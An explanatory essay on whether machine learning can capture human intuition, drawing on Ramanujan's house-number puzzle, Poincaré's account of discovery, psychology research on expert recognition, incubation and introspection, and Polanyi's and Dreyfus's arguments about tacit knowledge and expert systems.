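# Can machine learning capture human intuition?

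## What exactly is being claimed?

Intuition is a judgement or idea whose source the thinker cannot report. A doctor may sense that a patient is sicker than the chart suggests, or a mathematician may know what form an answer will take before having any argument for it. Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by using examples or rewards to adjust the numbers inside them, instead of writing their rules by hand. Most of today's prominent AI systems are built this way. People have argued since the 1960s about whether computers can do what humans do by intuition. This bears on a larger dispute about whether engineers can reach general intelligence by gradually improving machine learning systems. General intelligence is the ability to do nearly the whole range of human intellectual work, including unfamiliar work.

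AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a good example for the sceptical side in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode. As Shah told it, people would put a very difficult problem to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and he would have the answer at once. When they asked how, he said he had asked himself what the answer should be. It should be a continued fraction, so he asked himself which one, and the answer came. Shah remarked that this "does not sound very decomposable."

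The story comes from the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, a friend of Ramanujan's from Cambridge, whose recollection appears on a page of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (IMSc) in Chennai. Mahalanobis read Ramanujan a puzzle from the *Strand Magazine* while Ramanujan stirred a pan over the fire. Another IMSc page gives the full wording. On a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, the house numbers on one side of house *x* add up to the same total as those on the other side. The solver has to find both *n* and *x*, knowing only that the street has more than 50 houses and fewer than 500. Ramanujan, still stirring, dictated a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) whose successive terms solved the puzzle for longer and longer streets.

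The puzzle can be solved by a textbook method. Setting the two sums equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Substituting *m* = 2*n* + 1 and *y* = 2*x* turns this into *m*² − 2*y*² = 1, a type of equation that mathematicians had known how to solve for centuries. The solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of two, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting it off at successive points produces a sequence of ordinary fractions, and every second one (3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on) gives a solution *m*/*y*. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, the only answer in the permitted range.

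So a method exists, and Ramanujan may well have known it. But he could not report how he recognized, on hearing about a street of houses, that the method applied. Mahalanobis's version is also less dramatic than the retelling. Mahalanobis thought the puzzle "not at all difficult" and had solved it himself in a few minutes by trial and error. He was amazed only by Ramanujan's general solution.

Shah raised the case as a difficulty for the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can break any task that matters into subtasks small enough for a person to do in a short time. He was not making the broader claim that machines can never have such flashes, and he immediately suggested that enough computation might discover intuitions of this kind.

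### The argument in steps

Cases like Ramanujan's can also support a much bolder conclusion:

1. Some intellectual work follows no recipe, where a recipe is a list of explicit steps, each small enough to follow without judgement.
2. That work depends on noticing what unconscious processing offers. Unconscious processing is mental work whose results reach awareness but whose steps do not.
3. Machine learning advances by small explicit steps.
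4. Machine learning therefore cannot do this work, and gradual engineering (improving AI systems by successive measurable changes, without first having a theory of intelligence) will not arrive at general intelligence.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims made separately, and it has no canonical author. The philosophers Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known defences of the claim about recipes. In *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) reported a hunch that the machine learning of the day, though powerful, was "simply not touching some of the functions of the human mind", and asked what those functions might be. The MIT Press Reader's *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* comes closest to the premise about small steps. It points out that in many problems a solver can tell how near the goal is, and that most learning algorithms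 depend on that measurement. In an insight problem, such as Archimedes' puzzle over the volume of an irregular crown, the solver often can't tell whether they have made any progress until the idea arrives.

Two of the premises are too vague to test as they stand. "Follows no recipe" might mean that the person doing the work cannot write a recipe down, or that no recipe exists. The street puzzle is a warning against inferring the second from the first. A sceptic can fairly answer that a recipe for solving an equation is not a recipe for thinking of it. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post about a scheme for answering hard questions by delegating sub-questions to copies of one person, makes the same distinction. Explicit verbal reasoning is good enough to check Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of his roughly 3,900 claims. But according to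 the post, there is no reason to think that the same sort of reasoning could have found them. This is a serious objection, and the algebra above does not answer it.

The premise about noticing describes how people do the work, but the conclusion follows only if there is no other way to do it. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly without going through anything a schoolchild goes through. A sceptic can reply that intuition is different from multiplication because we know of no other way to get the result, but then the argument depends on what machines turn out to be able to do and no longer settles the question in advance.

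The premise about small steps is harder to assess without some idea of how engineers make these systems.

### Written programs and trained networks

A programmer writing a program by hand has to decide what the computer will check and in what order. To recognise cats in photographs, one might write instructions that search each picture for ears and whiskers. Programmers spent decades on such attempts and kept running into exceptions, according to *Logic vs intuition*, an essay that likens hand-written code to logic and machine learning to intuition. For example, a cat with its back to the camera shows no whiskers, and many other animals have ears.

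With a neural network nobody writes such instructions. The network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. At the start the weights are close to random and the answers are worthless. The training procedure then feeds in a picture, compares the output with the correct label, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error:

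new weight = old weight − *η* × (rate at which the error changes with that weight)

Here *η* is a small number that the engineers choose. The procedure repeats this step over a very large set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts helped write, says that when a network is trained on images, its early layers typically come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. No programmer put those features in. Once training ends, the weights stay frozen while people use the system, which Deep Learning with Python's chapter *Future of AI* counts among the method's weaknesses.

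A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chain of thought is the intermediate text that such a model writes before its answer, roughly equivalent to working on paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits significant recent gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, to techniques that use more computing power for these intermediate steps.

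Each word in a model's chain of thought comes from an enormous amount of arithmetic that nobody designed for the purpose, even though the chain can look very much like a recipe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the models learn their own strategies during training, that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us".

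Reinforcement learning leaves the method even more open, because engineers reward good outcomes without prescribing the steps that lead to them. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis use the board game Go as an example in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019). Two copies of a program play each other a very large number of times, and after each game the training procedure reinforces all the moves that led to the win, so nobody has to know why a given move was good. This description fits AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. Denning and Lewis apply it to the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but that version also learned from human games.

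The claim that "machine learning advances by small explicit steps" is true in at least three ways. Training changes the weights by small amounts according to an explicit formula. The finished network runs on multiplications and additions, each of which a person could do by hand. And companies improve their systems from one version to the next through changes whose effects they can measure. None of these steps is a step in recognising a cat, let alone in seeing that a puzzle about houses calls for a continued fraction. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic also needs the premise, missing from the list, that whatever people build by small explicit steps can itself think only in small explicit steps that someone could have written down. The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is far from obvious. The cat recogniser already counts against it, at least for perception.

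Machine learning and intuition both give answers without reasons, but so does a coin toss. The similarity therefore does not make them the same thing, although *Logic vs intuition* is inclined to suggest that it does.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People who doubt that machines can have intuition sometimes call intuitive thought irreducible. This can mean that the thinker cannot state the steps, that nobody can decompose the task by splitting it into parts for separate workers and recombining their results, or that no computer could carry out the process. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one.

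Ramanujan's puzzle shows that a task can be divisible even when the person who solved it cannot state the steps. Suppose about 450 people each received a different street length between 50 and 500, worked out *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and checked whether it was a perfect square. Only the person with 288 would find one. None of them would need insight or need to talk to the others. Someone would have to think of the test first, and the crowd would not produce Ramanujan's general solution, but it would answer the question the *Strand* printed.

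The reverse also happens. In an earlier episode, Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah imagined giving the last problem in a differential geometry textbook to a group of people who know no differential geometry and have ten minutes each, too little time to read the book. They would struggle because the understanding has to build up in one person's head over weeks, and it is hard to see how to divide that process among many people. The knowledge itself can be put into words, since the definitions and theorems are all in the book.

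A problem that cannot be divided among workers may still be computable. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems inherently serial and illustrates them with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently; in a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so extra helpers are of little use. A calculation can be pictured as a circuit whose width represents the number of workers and whose depth represents the number of rounds they need. In the paper's formal definition, a yes-or-no problem is inherently serial if no circuit can solve it with a width that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size and a depth that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20, so a problem that parallelises well might take 20 rounds, or 400 (20 squared),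 while working through it one step at a time might take a million.

The simplest example Liu and colleagues give is Rule 110. It starts with a row of black and white cells, and eight simple rules set the colour of each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. The cells within a row can be computed in parallel, but there is, in general, no known way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row without working through the rows in between. This relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption that some problems solvable in reasonable time can't be solved much faster in parallel. The claim also concerns the general case, and particular instances may have shortcuts. With those reservations, Rule 110 is about as indivisible as a task can be, yet an ordinary laptop computes it easily. By their analysis, a single pass through a language model's fixed number of layers is not enough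 for tasks of this type, but a model can handle them if it writes out a chain of thought, because each new word adds another step in sequence.

"Cannot be computed" is a different kind of claim. Mathematicians know of problems that no program can solve. The standard example is determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Work that began with Alan Turing in 1936 proved that no program can do this. Faster hardware does not help, and neither does machine learning, since a trained network is also a program. If some part of human thought were uncomputable in this sense, no digital computer could capture it, and the sceptic would be right. But showing this would take a proof, or at least strong evidence about what the brain does, and a person's inability to say where an idea came from is neither.

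Writers do move from the weaker claim to the stronger one. Denning and Lewis recall that the builders of expert systems, programs made of rules that engineers drew from interviews with specialists, soon ran into a problem: "Experts seem to know things that cannot be described as rules." They end their American Scientist article by concluding that human intelligence is not computable, a conclusion they call tantalizing and probably unpopular. They appeal to the structure of the brain and to the social networks through which people hold much of their knowledge, but neither shows that no program could do the same work. Neural networks, which they also discuss, are an awkward case for them. They observe that these networks are very hard to explain because any explanation is scattered across thousands of weights, yet such a network is a computable process, even though nobody can state its steps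 as rules.

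## How does human intuition work, and what does noticing it add?

Henri Poincaré's 1908 essay *Mathematical Creation* is the best-known account of an idea that came to someone after he had stopped working. Nearly thirty years earlier, the French mathematician had spent two weeks trying to prove that what he called Fuchsian functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that one class of the functions did exist. He then worked deliberately, guided by analogy with a more familiar family of functions. After that he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He sat down,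 went on with a conversation, and checked the idea when he got home.

A Fuchsian function keeps the same value when one replaces its input *z* with (*az* + *b*)/(*cz* + *d*), for certain sets of real numbers with *ad* − *bc* = 1. Each replacement moves the points of a half-plane. These movements leave every distance unchanged if one measures distance by the rules of hyperbolic geometry, in which a line can have many parallels through one point. Hyperbolic geometry therefore applied to a problem about functions. Poincaré already knew both subjects, and on the step of the omnibus he realized that they used the same transformations.

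Poincaré suggested that conscious work shakes ideas loose, and that they keep colliding and combining after the thinker turns to something else. Most of the combinations are worthless, and the thinker never sees them. In a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he compares the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have already passed an earlier examination. He proposed that an aesthetic sense does the earlier screening, because useful combinations in mathematics tend to be elegant, and elegance catches the attention. He found some evidence for this in the sudden ideas that occasionally turned out to be false, which would nearly always have been beautiful if true. But inspiration never gave him the result of a long calculation, and it came only after days of effort that had seemed to lead nowhere.

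A filter alone can't explain how the mind finds good combinations, because there are too many to check. Fifty ideas can form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples, and more than a thousand trillion combinations of any size. Something must therefore choose which ideas to combine. Poincaré thought the preliminary conscious work did this by stirring up only relevant ideas, but he did not explain how a person knows what is relevant. His report is also an old memory from one exceptional man, so it is better to treat it as two hypotheses: that the mind selects ideas by a process the thinker can't observe, and that this process continues during a break.

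### Intuition as recognition

Psychologists made the first hypothesis more precise by studying chess. Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider those moves at all. To find out what the stronger players were seeing, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game, with about two dozen pieces, for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory (*Perception in Chess*, 1973). A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared and everyone placed only a few correctly.

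So the master's advantage came from remembering familiar arrangements, such as a castled king behind its pawns, as single units, and not from a better memory in general. He set pieces down in quick bursts with pauses between them, and the pieces within a burst usually had some chess relation to one another, which fits this explanation. But the experiment had just three participants, one at each skill level, and its result for random boards was not quite right. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed the later experiments in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996) and found that strong players generally keep a small advantage even on random boards, though it is much smaller than their advantage on real positions. This barely weakens the theory, because someone who knows a great many patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance.

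Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find out where they disagreed about expert intuition. Klein had spent his career on its successes and Kahneman on its failures. Both accepted Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In this account, a situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. The article cites Chase and Simon's estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight.

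Klein's own research began with the commanders of firefighting crews. Under pressure, the commanders usually came up with only one plan, though he and his co-workers had expected them to compare perhaps two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If the plan worked in their imagination, they used it, and if not, they changed it or went to the next most plausible one. In this account, intuition supplies the candidate and deliberate thought tests it, and Poincaré gave them the same roles.

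Kahneman and Klein also describe a case closer to that of the doctor who senses that a patient is sicker than the chart suggests. Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. By Simon's definition, they were doing the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. Small children can also tell a dog from a cat without knowing how, and people don't find that mysterious.

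Kahneman and Klein think recognition is enough to explain creative intuitions too, such as Poincaré's, or Ramanujan's about the street of houses. They argue that these intuitions also consist of finding valid patterns in memory, and that some people are much better at it than others. Their example is the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that goes with three given words. People find *cheese* almost at once for *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*, but most people fail to find *sky* for *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, although everybody accepts it on hearing it.

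The example also exposes a weakness in the definition. Accepting *sky* is recognition in the ordinary sense, but finding it takes a search through memory, and calling that search recognition does not explain how it finds the right word so quickly. The chess experiment tested people on patterns they had seen many times, whereas nobody had seen the link between Fuchsian functions and hyperbolic geometry before Poincaré did, although he already knew both subjects. The recognition account has strong support for skilled judgement in familiar situations. Extending it to discoveries is reasonable, but there is much less direct evidence for doing so.

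### When an intuition deserves trust

If intuition is recognition, it can only be as good as the patterns a person has had the chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that expert intuition needs an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the expert is judging, and enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander meets both conditions, because burning buildings give warnings before they collapse and the commander sees many fires. A stock trader has very few valid cues to learn from, even after years in the job, because a share's price already reflects what the public knows about the company.

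Practice produces confidence even without valid cues. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident the next time. An environment can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

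Even sound intuition is inconsistent, and some of that inconsistency feels like a subtle response to the individual case. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple formula, a weighted sum of the eleven test scales, to each clinician's judgements. On new cases the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although they had no information that the clinicians lacked. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people often reach different conclusions about the same case on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer.

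Good and bad intuitions feel alike to the person having them. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once and feels as obvious as a correct answer would, but the ball costs five cents. About half the students at the most selective American universities got this wrong. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers who once argued over whether expert intuition exists now broadly agree that it does, under conditions that can be specified. Because the strength of a hunch is a poor guide to its quality, judging it requires looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning that environment.

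### Does the mind keep working during a break?

Poincaré's second hypothesis was that work on a problem continues while the thinker is busy with something else. Psychologists call a break from a problem incubation. In the usual experiment, two groups get the same problem and the same total working time, but one group has to take a break in the middle. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of 117 such studies and found that the break helped by about 0.32 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who had a break did better than about 63 per cent of those who had none. The benefit was about twice as large for divergent tasks, such as listing as many uses for a brick as possible. Some researchers have found no benefit, and since studies that find an effect have long been more likely to be published, the true average is probably somewhat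 lower than the published one.

A benefit from the break does not prove that the solver made hidden progress during it. They may have rested, gone back to the problem now and then without mentioning it, come across a useful hint, or forgotten a wrong approach that was blocking the right one. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship tested this last idea around 1990, using word puzzles like *cottage*, *swiss*, *cake*. They showed some participants misleading words along with the puzzles. Breaks helped these participants most, and the misleading words had faded from their memory by the time they tried again, so forgetting could explain the benefit.

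The benefit of a break also depends on what people do during it, in ways that every simple explanation struggles to account for. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding tasks reduced the benefit, which is surprising if unconscious work needs no attention or if breaks help by taking people's minds off a bad idea. On word-based insight problems, a light task helped more than rest, though rest should help most if the benefit comes from recovering or from secretly returning to the problem. They concluded that there is probably more than one kind of incubation effect.

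A bold modern version of Poincaré's claim is unconscious thought theory, which the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed in the 2000s. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Henri Poincaré* presents Poincaré as anticipating the theory. In a typical experiment, people read dozens of facts about several apartments or cars, one of which is clearly the best. Some then think about the choice while others do a distracting puzzle. Dijksterhuis reported that the distracted people chose better. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also pooled the earlier studies and concluded that the reported successes came mainly from small samples.

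So breaks help a little, at least on some kinds of problem, but nobody has shown convincingly that they help because the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. Before Poincaré saw the match at the omnibus in Coutances, he may have been working on it all along without knowing it, or a few days of travel may have cleared away whatever had stopped him from seeing it.

### What noticing adds

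Even if the processing behind an intuition is hidden, a person can notice its results and use them. A nurse who feels uneasy about a baby can order a test, or can talk herself out of the feeling. Mathematicians describe something similar, such as Terence Tao's mathematical "smell". Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal among the marks of genuine expertise. Does the feeling carry information when the person has nothing else to go on?

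In *Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (1990), Kenneth Bowers and colleagues found that people could sense that a word puzzle had an answer before they solved it. They showed people two sets of three words side by side. One set had a common associate, as *playing*, *credit* and *report* have *card*. The other, such as *still*, *pages* and *music*, had none. After a few seconds, anyone who had not found the answer had to guess which set had one. People guessed right about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The effect is small, but by design it comes only from cases in which the person had not solved the puzzle.

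In another task, Bowers and colleagues gave people fifteen clue words one at a time, all loosely related to one solution, and asked for a guess after each. People typically needed about ten clues to reach a guess that felt like a promising hunch. Judges who rated the earlier guesses found that they had already been getting closer to the solution for some time. Part of this progress must come from the design, since each new clue added information.

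The feeling may be a faint pleasure in how easily words read. Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack (2009) argued that related words are slightly easier to read together and that this ease is pleasant. People were more willing to say that a set of words belonged together when the researchers made the words easier to read by changing their contrast with the background, or flashed a smiling face too briefly for people to see. This looks like a laboratory version of Poincaré's aesthetic sense, and it goes wrong in the same way, because people can mistake a pleasant feeling from another source for a sign of meaning.

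The American philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin turned noticing into a method that people can practise. He and his co-workers at the University of Chicago studied recordings of therapy sessions and came to believe that the patients who improved talked in a distinctive way, stopping, groping for words, and trying again. They were consulting what Gendlin called a "felt sense", a vague bodily sense of a whole situation that a person cannot yet put into words. In *Focusing* (1978) he gave the example of a traveller who knows she has forgotten something and runs through the possibilities. She thinks of one thing she really did forget, but the unease stays until she hits on the right one. People using the method do this deliberately with a personal problem. They wait for the feeling, propose a word or image for it, check it against the feeling, and keep changing it until it fits.

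There is some evidence for the method in psychotherapy. Raters can score how far a patient's speech refers to this kind of inner sense, and a 2017 meta-analysis by Antonio Pascual-Leone and Nikita Yeryomenko found that higher scores correlated with better outcomes, at roughly 0.2. Other causes could explain a correlation that size (patients who are already recovering may find it easier to talk this way), and feeling better after therapy is different from getting a right answer. Gendlin's comparison of word and feeling describes well what people do when they search for the right phrase, but it is unknown whether practice at it makes anyone better at mathematics or diagnosis.

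The best evidence against relying on such feelings comes from puzzles that people solve by a sudden insight. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) compared these with school algebra problems. In one insight problem, a prisoner whose rope was half as long as he needed divided it in half, tied the two parts together and escaped. Students had to work out that he split the rope lengthwise. Before starting, each student ranked five unsolved problems by how likely they thought they were to solve each one. They then worked on each problem for up to four minutes, and every 15 seconds they marked how close they felt to the answer on a line from cold to hot.

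The students' forecasts were somewhat informative for algebra. Their ranking of the problems had a correlation of 0.40 with their later success, where 0 means the ranking carries no information and 1 means it is perfect. For the insight problems the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students also overestimated themselves more on the insight problems, where they expected to solve 59 per cent and solved 34 per cent, than on algebra, where they expected 73 per cent and solved 55 per cent. The group's success rate on each insight problem predicted an individual's results much better, at 0.77, than the individual's own feeling did. As the students worked, their sense of being close to the answer ("warmth") rose gradually before a correct algebra answer but stayed fairly flat before a correct insight, until the answer arrived.

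Metcalfe and Wiebe describe a more troubling result from an earlier experiment of Metcalfe's. On 78 per cent of the problems people solved, their warmth rose by no more than one point out of ten before the solution came. It tended to climb steadily before wrong answers, so in that experiment a growing sense of progress was a mild warning that the answer would be wrong.

This supports the MIT Press Reader's claim that people facing an insight problem often cannot tell whether they are getting closer, but the difference in the warmth curves was moderate, and only 39 students supplied usable ratings. Metcalfe and Wiebe also chose their insight problems largely because other writers had called them that, and they admit the criterion was poorly defined. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) had 51 people watch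 short videos of magic tricks, try to work out how each was done, and say whether the answer had come by insight. Answers that came by insight were more often correct than the others, but this time the warmth ratings did not differ between the two kinds.

Bowers's and Metcalfe's results need not conflict, because they asked people different things. Bowers's participants judged whether an answer existed, while Metcalfe's judged how near they were to it and whether they would get there. People can have some sense of whether an answer exists but very little sense of how close they are or whether they will find it. A flat warmth curve doesn't prove that nothing builds up before an insight, because it records only what people feel. The drifting guesses in Bowers's second task suggest that solvers can make progress without feeling it.

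### Noticing a signal and explaining it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are mostly guessing when they explain where a hunch came from. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name remembers it at once, but if asked how they found it, can only say that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson claimed that the processes behind judgement and problem solving are hidden from us in much the same way, and that we fail to notice because a plausible explanation is always at hand.

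Their best-known evidence comes from a shop, where they laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The further to the right a pair lay, the more people chose it, with shares of 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right. People said they chose a pair for its knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs, including *ocean–moon*, and later had to name a detergent. The pairs that hinted at the answer doubled the share who named the intended brand, Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

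Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment on insight by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Maier wanted them to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, he walked past and brushed against a cord, which set it moving, and many found the solution within a minute. Most of them did not mention the hint when explaining how they solved it. One, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He no doubt did picture them, but he was wrong to think that this was what led him to the solution.

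People may not even notice that their minds have changed. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students who believed they had chosen to write an essay against their own opinion shifted towards what they had written. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week before, the students reported their new opinion as the old one. This can happen because people lack full access to their mental processes, without any Freudian urge to hide things from themselves. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review of the research, treats this more ordinary reason separately from repression.

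The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stockings experiment, because introspection is aimed at the process of deciding and was never supposed to reveal the psychological causes behind it. A shopper may be right that she compared the pairs and settled on the last, while having no idea that its position influenced her. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls introspection worthless, but it doesn't much help someone who hopes to get a recipe for an intuition by asking the person who had it, because the recipe would have to include the causes that introspection misses. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that people's explanations are sometimes correct, but they think this happens when the real cause is also the obvious one, so that an outsider could have guessed it equally well.

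Looking for reasons can also make a judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Students who only tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people wrote down the reasons that were easiest to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match. Agreement with professional tasters is only one standard for judging jam, and the sample was small, but writing down reasons evidently led students away from a judgement they could otherwise have made.

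Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) reported a similar effect in problem solving. People who had to put their thinking into words did worse on insight problems but not on ordinary ones. The effect may not be general, since Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg (2004) found no harm when people thought aloud while working on another classic insight puzzle, fixing a candle to a wall.

The nurses in the intensive care unit had good intuitions that they could not explain, but researchers were able to find an explanation. The researchers, whose work Kahneman and Klein describe, asked the nurses what they had seen and when in particular cases, rather than relying on their general account of their skill. From many such cases they compiled a list of cues, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed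 the list, and it became a training course for beginners. Finding the explanation took outsiders, real incidents and a check against other nurses' experience, which a person looking inward lacks. Ramanujan's account of the street puzzle is believable because he describes what came to mind without offering a theory of where it came from, but that also makes the account useless as a method.

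## If nobody can state the recipe, is there no recipe?

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was recognizing faces. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe that friend well enough for a stranger to find them. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully state.

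Another of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. Physics gives the size of the correction. If the bicycle leans at an angle *θ* and moves at speed *v*, the curve that balances the lean has

curvature = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and curvature is one divided by the radius. A cyclist leaning five degrees at 18 kilometres an hour needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At twice the speed the radius has to be four times as large. Almost no cyclist knows this, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

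There is a short rule for balancing a bicycle, but it does not help the rider. Polanyi's claim is about what people can say about their skills, and it leaves open whether a recipe exists. Hubert Dreyfus tried to show that much of human intelligence has no recipe.

### Fitting a rule and following one

A law can describe behaviour exactly without playing any part in producing it. Dreyfus opens one chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) with the example of the planets, which do not solve the differential equations that describe their orbits. Similarly, the bicycle formula describes successful riding but does not show what happens in the rider's brain.

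Dreyfus used this distinction to separate two beliefs, both of which he rejected. Psychologists who modelled the mind on a computer believed that people unconsciously follow rules like those in a program. Many AI researchers needed only the weaker belief that some set of rules fits people's behaviour, whatever people are really doing, and that a computer following those rules will behave the same way.

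Dreyfus thought there was no good evidence for the unconscious rules. Chess players report that they zero in on a promising part of the board, and he argued that a psychologist who insists they must be running through a hidden checklist has assumed that the mind is like a program. This is a fair complaint, but the players' reports don't show whether they follow unconscious rules. People can be unaware of what causes their judgements, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. Dreyfus himself accepted that linguists had found formal rules for much of grammar, though few speakers could state them.

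Against the weaker belief, Dreyfus argued that people can break the rules of language and still make sense. "The idea is in the pen" is clear enough in a conversation about promising authors. A program with rules about what fits inside fountain pens and playpens would have to reject the sentence or guess. Its programmer could add a rule for unusual uses of "in", but speakers could break that rule too and still be understood from context. Dreyfus concluded that people would understand something the rules did not cover, however many levels of rules a programmer wrote.

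This is a strong argument against writing down rules for the use of each word, but a much weaker one against other kinds of rules, such as the arithmetic inside a neural network, which contains no explicit rule about pens. Today's language models can explain the sentence, although nobody gave them a rule for it.

### What expert systems showed

The builders of expert systems tested Polanyi's claim in practice by trying to get specialists to tell what they knew. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers as if-then rules, and ran the program on real cases. The specialist then reviewed the program's mistakes and explained what the rules had left out, and the engineer added or changed rules.

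MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, chose antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 was a specialist's estimate of the strength of the evidence. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the program combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

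With a few hundred such rules, MYCIN did very well. In a 1979 evaluation, eight outside specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford faculty. Expert systems also worked in industry. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, for years to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. So specialists in a narrow field could explain a good deal of what they knew when they were questioned patiently. The neonatal nurses, whose cues became a training course, are another example.

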